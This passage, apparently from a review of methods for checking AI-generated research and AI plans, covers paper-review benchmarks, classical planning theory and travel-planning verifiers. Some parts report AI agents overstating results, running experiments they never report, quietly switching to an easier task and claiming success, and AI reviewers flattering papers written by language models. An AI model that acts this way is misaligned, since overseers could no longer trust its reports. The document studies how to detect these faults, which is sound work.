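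When a paper compares AI agents, the reviewer also needs to know how much computing each system used, because an agent that makes more attempts tends to score higher. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hajimiri and colleagues, which found that web-browsing agents with add-on memory and skill modules rarely beat a plain agent allowed to process the same amount of text.

### A question not worth asking

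In another of Beel and colleagues' trials, The AI Scientist announced an energy-efficient learning algorithm. Part of its evidence was that training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, though memory use had gone up. A reviewer could repeat the timings to check whether the one-second saving was real, but that would not show whether the saving was worth having.

Some of this question can be split into claims. "People who run these programs care more about time than memory" is a claim about users, and a reviewer could ask them. The value of RillNet's 18% improvement depends partly on whether it would lead a flood agency to issue any warning earlier, which the agency could work out from its own rules. In both cases, the evidence is outside the paper. Even with that evidence, someone still has to judge whether the benefit was worth the effort, compared with other things the researchers could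 have studied.

The AI Scientist was also bad at checking whether an idea is new, which should be easier. It labelled all twelve ideas in the trial as novel, including e-fold cross-validation, although the database it searched contained papers that used that exact name. Such systems still seem to be weak at checking novelty. Ding and colleagues found that only 9 of 24 systems reported any method for doing so, and none reported independent evidence that its method worked.

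*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) explains that novelty and significance are hard to judge piece by piece because they depend partly on what researchers in a field already know and care about, whereas validity depends on the argument inside the paper. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links its claims to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind them. Reviewers could then check the links one at a time.

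A blueprint would help with some design faults, because reviewers can question an assumption that the authors had to write down. It would help less with unreported runs, since the diagram contains only what the authors put in it, and Ma does not claim that it would help with significance. However, Ma points out that reviewers can sometimes form a first view of significance from the abstract, while checking validity means following long chains of reasoning. A reviewer who knows the field may therefore find a pointless research question one of the easiest faults to notice.

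### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four faults, with and without the records of the research. For each fault, they gave Gemini rules for spotting it and tested the model on 200 examples. Half of the examples had the fault, so guessing would have been right half the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from the paper, logs and code |
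|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results selected after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it saw only the paper. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30.0% of the sound examples. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the projects flagged for that fault would have it.

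These results, like Beel and colleagues', are now mainly of historical interest. The systems and the auditor are old, the auditor knew which fault to look for, and the researchers planted some of the faults by hand. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but it would still have trouble detecting an unreported experiment from the paper alone.

Beel and colleagues recommended that AI-generated studies come with logs that include abandoned runs, and Luo and colleagues wanted journals and conferences to require logs and code. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found released code for 20 and an account of how results were selected for 16, but the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider reconstruct a run for only 9. For the other 15, a reviewer has almost no way to check the claim "all runs are reported". The figure for selection is less certain than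 the others, because when a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two classifiers agreed on selection for only six.

A released log may also be incomplete. Ding and colleagues warn that anything an agent does outside the monitored software leaves no entry. They suggest having someone other than the agent set the measure of success, the data and the threshold before the run, so the agent cannot switch to an easier task and report success on that. The same precaution would deal with the twenty comparisons, as long as the agent could not register twenty plans and publish only the one that worked. A public register would prevent such selective publication, and Ding and colleagues cite a proposal by Bisht and colleagues for a central register of AI-generated hypotheses.

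### Does reading the whole paper work better?

Someone who reads a whole paper can notice what is missing from it. The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers constantly asked for more datasets, stronger baselines and further controls. It is less clear whether AI reviewers are good at noticing such gaps.

Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer on the seven manuscripts the system had written. It recommended rejecting all of them and correctly flagged their reliance on one small dataset, but it missed every fault that Beel and colleagues considered truly serious. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that conference reviewers had accepted, so its rejections carried little information.

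Ou and colleagues gave four models a full paper and a claim from it that a human reviewer had disputed, and asked them to find a weakness in the claim. The best of the four was OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o, another of the four, also judged the objections, and it rated more than 80% of them as different from the human reviewer's. A different objection can still be right, but many of those the team read were too generic to be useful.

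The models also had trouble working out which claims a reviewer's objection disputed, as did the experts. In a small pilot, pairs of experts averaged 28.5 on a scale where 100 means they always chose the same claims. An objection to a paper's overall argument may not have one obvious target, which would explain some of the disagreement.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whole-paper reading more directly with SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors. The original authors had acknowledged each error, and each was serious enough for a correction or retraction. Models received the full text and figures and had to list every error they could find. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the acknowledged errors. Over four attempts it found 37.8% of the errors at least once, so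 a single reading was not very reliable.

The precision of 6.1% is probably a little too low, because SPOT counts any real error missing from its list as a false alarm. More importantly, most of the errors on the list are each confined to one part of a paper. Son and colleagues kept only errors that a reader could locate in a particular section, figure, equation or table, and they removed those that required outside data or code. Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment.

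Much stronger models took part in the November 2026 benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, which covered mathematics, numbers and general issues as well as citations. The 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers all appeared after the models' training data ended. The team made three altered copies of each. Every copy had one error of each type, at one of three levels:

- **Subtle:** for example, a small difference between a number in the abstract and the same number in the text.
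- **Clear:** for example, a description of the methods that does not match the results.
- **Blatant:** for example, percentages that add up to more than 100.

One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total. Three language models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had found the planted errors. A person checked these decisions for only one paper.

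The team tested twelve reviewing systems. Eight of them came from running four AI reviewers in two ways, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions on how to check each type of error. The table shows the share of errors that these eight systems and Skepthical found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
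|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, using Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

The short request, which comes closest to asking for an ordinary reading of the whole paper, did worse than the detailed instructions in every pair, though only slightly for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics. Claude Code could run programs in both conditions, but in astrophysics it wrote scripts to check the papers only when given the detailed instructions. Telling a model what to check clearly helps with errors confined to one place.

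Dividing the work among specialised modules, as Skepthical does, helped less consistently. In astrophysics, Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 given the same detailed instructions, but the difference in machine learning was within the margin of error. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review the original papers to see how often they raised false alarms. Only 2.8% of Skepthical's objections in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly wrong. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues.

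The detailed instructions roughly halved the number of general objections, even though those objections were rarely wrong. A model that works through a long list of specific checks may therefore produce fewer comments on the paper as a whole. However, the detailed instructions also helped every model detect more of the planted general errors, so the effect of fewer general objections is unclear.

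AI reviewers may be more lenient with papers by AI systems than these results suggest. Ding and colleagues cite 2025 audits in which AI reviewers overrated papers written by language models and gave shallow, overly positive feedback.

Neither SPOT nor the November benchmark shows whether whole-paper reading is better at finding the faults in this section. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and significance for the same reasons they left out novelty. A future benchmark could test for some of these faults by deleting a control experiment from a good paper and checking whether reviewers ask for it, although specialists might disagree about whether the paper needed it. To test for unreported runs, the benchmark would also have to give reviewers the logs.

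## How the steps of a plan affect one another

Whether a step of a plan works depends on the state that other steps leave behind. "Paint the floor" and "carry the furniture out" are both good advice for someone redecorating a room, but only if the furniture goes first. The claims in a research paper and the premises of an argument do not change one another in this way. If RillNet's error was 18% lower, that stays true even if every other claim in the paper is false.

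A reviewer can still sometimes check a plan in pieces. Researchers in classical planning, a branch of AI that took shape around 1970, worked out when this is safe and what each piece has to include.

### States, preconditions and effects

Much of this work builds on a problem-solving program for robots, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described before it was finished. STRIPS represents the world at one moment as a state, which is a set of conditions that hold, such as "the robot is in the hall". It describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and its effects, which it splits into two lists:

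- **Add list:** what the action makes true.
- **Delete list:** what the action makes false, or at least no longer certain.

Running an action gives:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

When the robot goes from the hall to the kitchen, the formula removes "the robot is in the hall" and adds "the robot is in the kitchen". Every other condition stays the same.

This carrying over is an assumption. An earlier system, by Green, needed a separate rule for each thing an action left alone, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot walks. After every walk, the system might have to prove again that a particular box had not moved. Researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of working out what an action does and doesn't change. Nilsson and Fikes got around it by listing only what an action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. This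 saves a lot of work, but it makes omissions dangerous, because the program will plan as if an action doesn't have any effect that is missing from its list.

### Two easy goals that obstruct each other

The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three toy blocks, shows how the steps of a plan can interfere with one another. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 planning program HACKER could not solve it without what he called a "hack". Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, credits the puzzle to Allen Brown.

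Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Moving block X from Y onto Z works like this:

- **Preconditions:** X is on Y, X is clear, and Z is clear.
- **Add list:** X is on Z, and Y is clear.
- **Delete list:** X is on Y, and Z is clear.

The table is an exception, since it always has room for another block and so always counts as clear.

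Building the tower means achieving two goals, "A is on B" and "B is on C". On its own, the first takes two moves and the second takes one. The table shows what happens when someone finishes one goal before starting the other, and when someone mixes the steps of both.

| | A on B first | B on C first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | C to the table | B onto C (B on C achieved) | C to the table |
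| Move 2 | A onto B (A on B achieved) | B to the table (B on C lost) | B onto C (B on C achieved) |
| Move 3 | A to the table (A on B lost) | C to the table | A onto B (A on B achieved) |
| Move 4 | B onto C (B on C achieved) | A onto B (A on B achieved) | – |
| Goals met at the end | Only B on C | Only A on B | Both |

In the first column, putting A on B makes "B is clear" false, so B can't move until A is taken off. In the second, putting B on C leaves A under two blocks. Continuing from either point would still complete the tower, but it would take five or seven moves in total instead of three.

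HACKER had trouble because it kept the steps for each goal together. In the three-move solution, the first move prepares for the last, and the middle move serves the other goal. A reviewer who marked the plans for "A is on B" and "B is on C" separately would rightly pass both, but carrying out one plan after the other fails in either order.

### Checking the links between steps

A reviewer can still check the three-move plan in pieces by checking the links between steps rather than the steps themselves. For each precondition, the reviewer finds the earlier step or the part of the starting state that supplies it, then checks that no other step can undo it before the step that requires it. The reviewer treats the goals as preconditions of the end of the plan.

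| Condition | Supplied by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| C is on A; C is clear | Start | C to the table |
| B is on the table; B is clear; C is clear | Start | B onto C |
| A is on the table; B is clear | Start | A onto B |
| A is clear | C to the table | A onto B |
| B is on C | B onto C | End |
| A is on B | A onto B | End |

That makes ten links, and all of them hold. For example, the last move requires B to be clear, and neither earlier move puts anything on B.

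Suppose the plan's last two moves are swapped, so that A goes onto B before B goes onto C. The link that supplies "B is clear" for moving B now contains a step that undoes that condition. The reviewer can see the fault without working out the rest of the state, and can also see how to fix it. An interfering step has to move either before the condition is supplied or after the step that needs it. Here, A has to go onto B after B has moved.

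All of these checks must pass for the plan to pass. A step that can't run supplies nothing, so each link depends on the links that let its supplying step run. If every link passes, the first step can run because the starting state supplies everything it needs. The second step can then run because everything it needs has been supplied and still holds, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

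If the order of the steps is fixed, a reviewer could instead write out the state after each step. Checking links saves much more work when a plan leaves the order partly open, as plans for several people or software agents often do. Ten steps can run in up to 3,628,800 orders, but if each step has three preconditions, there are only 30 links, not counting those for the goals. For each link, eight other steps might undo the condition if a step supplies it, or nine if it comes from the starting state. The first step must get its three preconditions from the starting state, so the reviewer has between 243 and 270 pairs of link and step to consider. The order of the steps rules many of them out immediately.

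### Chapman's exact test

The link check never passes a faulty plan if the lists of preconditions and effects are right, but it can reject a sound one. Suppose two technicians, working without coordination, each switch an alarm off, make a repair and switch it back on. The alarm always ends up on, because each technician finishes by switching it on. But the check accepts neither "on" as the supplier, because the other technician's "off" might come after it. Kambhampati and Nau (1996) give an abstract version of this example in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, crediting it to Mark Drummond.

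Chapman had already published a test that handles such cases, the modal truth criterion. Later papers usually cite it from the 1987 journal version. "Modal" refers to the difference between what must be true and what could be. A condition must hold at a given point, in every order the plan allows, if and only if:

1. The starting state, or a step that must come earlier, makes the condition true.
2. For every step that could come earlier and could make the condition false, there is another step that must come between it and the given point and makes the condition true again.

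The alarm plan passes because each technician turns the alarm on after turning it off. Chapman calls a step that undoes a condition a "clobberer" and a step that restores it a "white knight". The full criterion also covers steps that leave a detail open, such as which block to move.

For each condition, the test checks combinations of a supplier, a clobberer and a white knight. A plan with n steps has about n³ of these, so ten steps give about 1,000 and a hundred steps give about a million. A computer can check a million combinations quickly, whereas the number of ways to order a hundred steps has 158 digits. Computer scientists call growth like n³ polynomial and generally treat problems whose running time grows this way as manageable.

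Chapman's proof had a gap because it assumed that the steps it mentioned could run. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, showed that this assumption is safe as long as the reviewer tests every precondition of every step. They also found that splitting the problem in the wrong way makes it harder. Checking a whole plan of this kind takes polynomial time, but checking only whether one condition will hold before one step, without requiring the rest of the plan to work, is NP-hard. This means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the plan.

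Answering the single question is harder than checking the whole plan because the reviewer has to consider orders in which some steps can't run, and work out what would happen then. When checking the whole plan, the reviewer rejects any plan that allows such an order, so they don't have to work out the consequences. The separate checks are easy partly because the reviewer will do all of them.

### Where checking in pieces breaks down

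Chapman's criterion works only if each step has fixed effects. Suppose block D has room for two blocks, and a plan puts blocks A, B and C on it in any order. Each step needs room for at least one block. A reviewer who checks whether another step takes the room A needs will find that B alone would leave one space, as would C alone. Every pair of steps passes, but the third block never fits because the first two fill D.

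Money, disk space and working hours can run out in the same way. Three payments of $40 from an account with $100 pass every pairwise check, and the third payment always bounces. A running total solves this particular problem. Chapman gives a rule for resources of this kind:

amount certain to be left = amount at an earlier point − all that steps could take out in between + all that steps are sure to put in

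Before any one of the payments, only $20 (100 − 40 − 40) is certain to be left, which is less than the $40 that payment needs. Chapman found an efficient test for each of several kinds of planning problem, but the tests were quite different.

There is probably no efficient test that covers all the ways steps can affect one another. Chapman proved that if a step's effects can depend on the state in which it runs, determining whether a condition holds in every order the plan allows is NP-hard. For example, a plan might have twenty steps that each turn on a switch, and an inspection whose result depends on which switches are on. If each step can run before or after the inspection, there are 2²⁰ cases, about a million, and every extra switch doubles the number. Chapman's proof turns a logical formula into a plan much like this one.

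This result concerns checking plans that leave the order of their steps open. If the order is fixed, a reviewer who knows the starting state can check the plan step by step, even when a step's effects depend on the state. The problem therefore doesn't arise for a numbered list of steps, but it may for a plan in which many agents work in parallel.

Finding a plan is a separate problem from checking one, and the two are easy to confuse:

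| Question | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan work in every order it allows, if effects are fixed and each step names the objects it uses? | Checking | Manageable (polynomial) |
| Does it work in every order, if effects depend on the state? | Checking | No known efficient method (co-NP-complete) |
| Can these steps run in at least one order that makes a given condition true? | Checking | No known efficient method (NP-hard) |
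| Does any plan reach this goal, if a state is a finite set of conditions? | Finding | Thought to be harder still (PSPACE-complete) |
| Does any plan reach this goal, if there can be infinitely many objects? | Finding | No program can answer every case (undecidable) |

The last result is also Chapman's. The one above it is Bylander's, as Nebel and Bäckström report.

Chapman made a mistake on the table's third question, whether some order works. Chapman said that swapping "must" and "could" in the criterion for what must be true would give a criterion for what could be true. Kambhampati and Nau show that it doesn't, using a plan that leaves the order of its two steps open. One step moves A from the table onto B, and the other moves A from B to the table. A starts on the table. By the swapped criterion, A could end up on B, because the step that puts it there could come last. But the other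 step would then have to come first, and it can't run while A is on the table. The only order that works leaves A on the table.

The reversed criterion fails because ten conditions that each hold in some order may not all hold in the same order, whereas ten that each hold in every order always hold together. *On the Complexity of Possible Truth* (Nau) proves that deciding whether some order works is NP-hard. A reviewer may therefore be able to show quickly that a plan fails in some orders, but have no quick way to find out whether it would succeed in another.

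Kambhampati and Nau also reject two conclusions that researchers had drawn from Chapman's work. Some, including Chapman, took the hardness result to mean that planning programs that leave the order of steps open could not cope with realistic actions. This confuses checking a plan with finding one, which requires only one order that works. A planner can pick any order that its draft allows and test just that one, which is quick. The planner UCPOP handles effects that depend on the state and needs only polynomial time for each round of its search, though the number of rounds can still be very large.

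Other researchers had tried to simplify the criterion by dropping the white knights. This does no harm in a program that builds plans, because the program can add ordering constraints until the simpler check passes. In the alarm example, it could have one technician finish before the other starts. But the simplified criterion is wrong as an exact test of an existing plan, because it rejects sound plans like the original alarm plan. A reviewer who uses the simple link check should therefore treat a failure as a reason to ask for a stricter order, not as proof that the plan would fail.

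### Sensible steps that fail together

Suppose an intruder has learned the password to a small company's database and damaged the data. The company writes this plan:

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the website offline | The website is online | The website is offline | The website is online |
| 2. Change the database password, and update it in the website's settings | The website is offline | The new password works | The old password works |
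| 3. Delete the damaged data | A backup exists | The disk has enough space | The damaged copy exists |
| 4. Run the script that restores last night's backup | The disk has enough space; the old password works | The data is clean | – |
| 5. Put the website back online | The data is clean; the new password works | The website is online | The website is offline |

Step 4 fails because the restore script still logs in with the old password. By then the company has deleted the damaged data, so it has no working database. Someone who marked the steps one at a time would probably approve all five, because each is sensible on its own and changing a stolen password early looks especially wise. The link check reveals the fault at once, because step 4 needs the old password and step 2 disables it.

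The company could repair the plan by restoring the backup before changing the password, or by keeping the order and putting the new password into the script. Both repaired plans pass every check based on the listed effects.

But a full backup may include the database's user accounts, in which case restoring it also restores the old password. With the first repair this is harmless, because the company changes the password afterwards. With the second, the website comes back with a password that no longer works, and the intruder's password works again. The check would have caught this if someone had written "the new password works" in the last column for step 4.

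### What the lists leave out

The link check is only as reliable as the lists of preconditions and effects it uses, so the coverage problem applies here too. Chapman acknowledged that the lists leave out a lot, and wrote that these restrictions made the planner in the 1985 report "almost useless as a real-world planner".

Side effects are the most obvious gap. In Chapman's example, moving a block to another room also moves whatever is sitting on it. Nilsson and Fikes partly remedied this by recording what each derived fact depends on. If "the boxes are next to each other" follows from where the two boxes are, STRIPS stops relying on it once either box moves. A reviewer could similarly note that "the new password works" depends on the database's user accounts, and then question any step that replaces them. This helps only if someone knows about the dependence.

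Some side effects harm things outside the plan. If the company's nightly backup job also logs in with the old password, it will fail every night after the password changes. The check would flag this only if someone listed the effect and also added "nightly backups still run" to the goals, because no step of the plan needs the backups.

Other people's reactions are harder to list as effects, because someone has to predict them first, and even a good prediction gives only a probability. For example, a colleague who sees that the website is down might restart it halfway through the restore. Chapman treats the actions of others and other unplanned events as an open problem. Some programs of the time made a new plan whenever something unexpected happened, but Chapman thought this inadequate for "the real world, which has tigers in it", where a planner has to prepare for surprises in advance.

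The check also doesn't account for the risk of irreversible steps. Step 3 deletes the damaged data, and the check allows this because no later step needs that data. In classical planning, actions always have their listed effects, so the restore can't fail once its preconditions hold, and deleting the only other copy does no harm. In reality the backup might be unreadable, and the damaged copy might then be the company's best chance of recovering anything. A reviewer can make the check detect this risk by giving step 3 a precondition that it does not strictly need, such as "someone has restored the backup on another machine and opened it". No step in the plan meets that condition, so the plan fails the check until someone adds a step that does.

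## Checking plans by constraints and by simulation

A reviewer without a list of every step's effects can still check a finished plan against a list of requirements, such as staying within budget and having a hotel for every night of a trip. Researchers have tried this extensively on travel plans, where many requirements are easy to state and a program can check most of them.

### How TravelPlanner scores a plan

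Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, wrote 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An AI agent searches a fixed database of nearly four million records and writes an itinerary. A language model then converts the itinerary into structured data, which a program checks against two types of constraint:

- **Commonsense constraints:** eight rules for any trip, such as not inventing hotels, not repeating restaurants, and staying at least as many nights as the accommodation requires.
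- **Hard constraints:** what the traveller asked for, such as a budget, a type of room or a cuisine.

Each type has two scores. Let plan p meet mₚ of the cₚ constraints of that type that apply to it, and let N be the number of plans. Then:

micro rate = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

macro rate = (number of plans with mₚ = cₚ) / N

The micro rate is the share of constraints that are met, and the macro rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of a given type. The final pass rate is the share of plans that the agent delivers within 30 steps and that meet every constraint of both types. The table shows the results of GPT-4-Turbo, the best model at the time, on the 1,000 test requests. In the easier version of the task, the model received the information it needed and only had to plan.

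| | Searching and planning | Planning only |
|---|---|---|
| Plans delivered | 93.1% | 100% |
| Commonsense constraints met (micro) | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans meeting all commonsense constraints (macro) | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard constraints met (micro) | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Plans meeting all hard constraints (macro) | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Final pass rate | 0.6% | 4.4% |

A large gap between the micro and macro rates is normal. If a planner meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time and its failures are independent, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its plans meet all eight. Without independence, the macro rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how often the failures occur in the same plans.

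The results also varied widely between constraints, which the average doesn't show. In the planning-only version, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, but only about a third of its plans respected the minimum stays, so at most about a third could have met all eight commonsense constraints. Multiplying the model's eight pass rates at each level of difficulty gives an estimate of about 12%, slightly below the actual 15.2%.

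Some constraints can't be checked independently of others. Ohio State University's NLP group, which built the benchmark, notes that the hard-constraint rates leave out plans with invented or missing details. A program can't check whether a trip is within budget if one of the hotels doesn't exist.

### From 0.6% to 97%

The 0.6% is now out of date. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *TripTailor* that a language model working with external checking programs later reached 20.6%. They also report 97% for the method in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024). That method combines a language model with a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying formal constraints. Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues (2025) object in *TripCraft* that both methods left out key constraints, which made the task easier.

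In January 2026, the agent system in *AutoRefine* (2026) passed 145 of 180 TravelPlanner tasks, or 80.6%. It did nearly as well on the hardest third (48 of 60) as on the easiest (50 of 60). Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is probably out of date too. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still used the same scoring method in November.

A high pass rate is less impressive when the planner works from the same rules as the scorer. For example, the planner in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) keeps a running total of the trip's cost using the scorer's arithmetic. This is a sensible way to stay within budget, but a planner built this way will repeat any mistake in the scorer's rules.

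### What a passing plan is worth

TravelPlanner's rules do not cover opening hours, so a plan can pass even if it sends the traveller to a closed museum. *TravelEval* (2026) checks opening hours but counts a violation only if the whole visit falls outside them, so arriving ten minutes before closing is allowed. *TREK* (2026) adds that TravelPlanner ignores the traveller's unstated preferences, and that its score depends on how a language model parses the itinerary.

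Shen and colleagues compared AI plans with highly rated human itineraries from online travel agencies, using 703 requests for trips in China. To count as better than the human itinerary, an AI plan had to pass every check of feasibility and basic good sense, then win at least one of two automatic comparisons. One used language models as judges, and the other used a model trained on pairs of itineraries.

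| Planner | Passed all checks | Passed and beat the human plan | Share of passing plans that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini with a fixed workflow | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

The last column follows from the other two. The workflow chose attractions first and then found restaurants and a hotel near them. Its plans passed about three times as often as GPT-4o's, but those that passed beat the human itinerary less often than GPT-4o's did, so the gain in quality was much smaller than the gain in pass rate.

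The checks also did not cover distance. Stops were 17 to 18 km apart on average in the plans by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, and 7.3 km apart in the human itineraries. Shen and colleagues measured this separately because there is no standard answer for how short a route should be.

These models are old, and the comparison favoured the human itineraries because a language model wrote each request from the human itinerary used in the comparison. The results still show that the pass rate and the quality of passing plans can move in different directions.

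A graded score can distinguish between plans that all pass or all fail. Chaudhuri and colleagues use five such scores, which cover meal times, the length of visits, distance from public transport, the order of stops and the traveller's tastes. The transport score for a stop d km from the nearest station is 1 − 0.5 × d/5 when d is at most 5, so a museum 2 km away scores 0.8.

Graded scores can rise even when no more of the plans would work. None of GPT-4o's seven-day plans passed every constraint, but their average meal score was 0.61. That score rose to 0.80 when the prompt described the meal times and other patterns that score well. The same prompt lowered the final pass rate on five-day trips from 1.74% to 0.43%.

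Graded scores can also measure the wrong thing. The score for the traveller's tastes compares words describing the traveller with the names of the places in the plan. A hotel with "luxury" in its name could score well for a traveller who likes luxury, even if its rooms are basic.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, combine pass/fail checks with graded ones:

- A plan with the wrong format or inaccurate information scores −3.
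- A plan that passes those checks but breaks a commonsense rule scores 0.
- Any other plan scores 2 + w₃ × quality + w₄ × fit, where "quality" covers things like pacing and "fit" is how well the plan suits the traveller. Both range from 0 to 1.

This prevents a pleasant but impossible trip from outscoring a dull one that works. To set the weights, the team had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts judging each pair. On pairs not used for tuning, the score matched the majority of experts 60.75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It is therefore only a rough guide to which plan is better. Even a perfect score could not match every expert, because two experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time.

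Qu and colleagues also used real customers' requests to test methods that combine language models with formal rules. A solver can only satisfy a request that has been turned into rules, and the language models had trouble turning such varied requests into rules that any plan could satisfy. As a result, only about 1% of the plans met the format requirements in preliminary tests. The team had put little effort into adapting the prompts, and these were not the methods that reached 97% on TravelPlanner.

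### Three ways to check order and interaction

Many of the travel constraints concern a single booking or a total, but the danger in the database recovery plan was that steps would interfere with one another. Three systems look for this kind of fault before anyone carries out the plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), built for household robots, has a language model read each action alongside its neighbours. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, simulates the plan one step at a time. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a case study, uses a language model to translate the plan into a formal model, then runs a model checker, a program that searches the model's possible runs for one that breaks a stated requirement.

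| | Sliding window | Simulation | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The task and the list of actions | The actions and formal rules that people wrote for that setting | The plan and its setting in plain language, which a language model formalises |
| What it catches | Missing, repeated or misplaced steps, if the evidence is nearby | Any action that can't run and any broken constraint, however far apart the steps are | The same faults as simulation, and potentially faults that occur only in some orders |
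| What it misses | Interference between distant steps | Anything the rules leave out | Anything the language model leaves out or mistranslates |

### The sliding window

VerifyLLM first translates the task into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that uses operators such as "always" and "eventually". For making tea, the formula is equivalent to "the robot heats water at some point, adds tea at some point and serves at some point". The formula doesn't specify the order, so a plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

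The language model therefore does most of the checking. It reads each action with up to five actions on either side, and can keep, move or remove the action or insert a missing one. In one example, the plan has a robot pour the tea twice but never put a tea bag in the cup. VerifyLLM removes the second pouring and adds the missing step.

Grigorev and colleagues tested the method on plans from a very small language model, using Claude as the checker. Order errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. Without the logic formula, order errors rose only to 9.8, so the formula contributed little. The measure of order errors is crude. It compares each position with the same position in a reference plan, so one harmless extra step at the start could make every later step count as wrong.

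A short window misses interference between distant steps because it never contains both of them. Suppose the database plan had twelve harmless steps, such as copying logs and notifying customers, between changing the password and running the restore script, which needs the old password. VerifyLLM would check each of these two steps without the other in its window, so both would look fine, and repeating the check in the same way wouldn't help.

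The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If each step is checked alongside the five actions on either side, the checks cover 135 of the 435 pairs of steps in a 30-step plan (31%), but only about 10% of the pairs in a 100-step plan.

Widening the window from five actions to seven lowered the F1 score in this study from 0.65 to 0.54, and the team suggests that the extra actions confused the model. A window of three scored 0.58. Today's models can handle much longer texts, so they could probably read most plans whole. Another option is to keep the window short but carry forward a record of what the earlier steps changed, as simulation does.

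### Step-by-step simulation

A simulator starts from the initial state and, before each action, checks that the action's preconditions hold. It then updates the state, much as STRIPS does. In the database plan, it would stop at the restore step, no matter how many steps separated the restore from the password change.

LexiCon also checks constraints on the whole run. In one task, an agent in a set of rooms has to reach a red ball. The green door must stay locked throughout, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 then or later. The shortest plan takes 4 actions without these constraints and 14 with them.

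Mantenoglou and colleagues show three faulty plans for this task:

- OpenAI's o3 had the agent pick up the box without first turning to face it.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it drop the box while facing a door, when it needed to face an empty space.
- DeepSeek R1 ignored the requirement to put the box in room 3.

R1's fault is the kind that a reviewer marking steps separately would miss, because the plan leaves out something that no other step needs.

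Planning became much harder for the models as constraints accumulated. On block-stacking problems, o3 found a shortest valid plan 76% of the time with one constraint, 30% with three and never with ten. Newer models would probably do much better. Checking a plan stays easy as constraints are added, because the checker only has to follow one plan from start to finish.

If its rules are correct, the simulator checks a plan exactly, but errors can enter when the model's answer is converted into formal actions. If an action doesn't match the required format, LexiCon replaces it with the valid action whose spelling is closest. This helps with typing errors, but it could also turn a wrong action into a right one, and the simulator would then accept a plan that the model did not write.

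### Translation into a formal model

LexiCon relies on people to write the rules for each setting, whereas Ramani and colleagues had a language model write them for each plan. The model listed the facts that could be true or false, the starting state, and the preconditions and effects of each action. It also stated the goal in temporal logic, as "eventually, all of these facts are true". NuSMV, a model checker, then tested whether the plan reached the goal.

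The team used a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems, in which the system only had to decide whether a plan was valid. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
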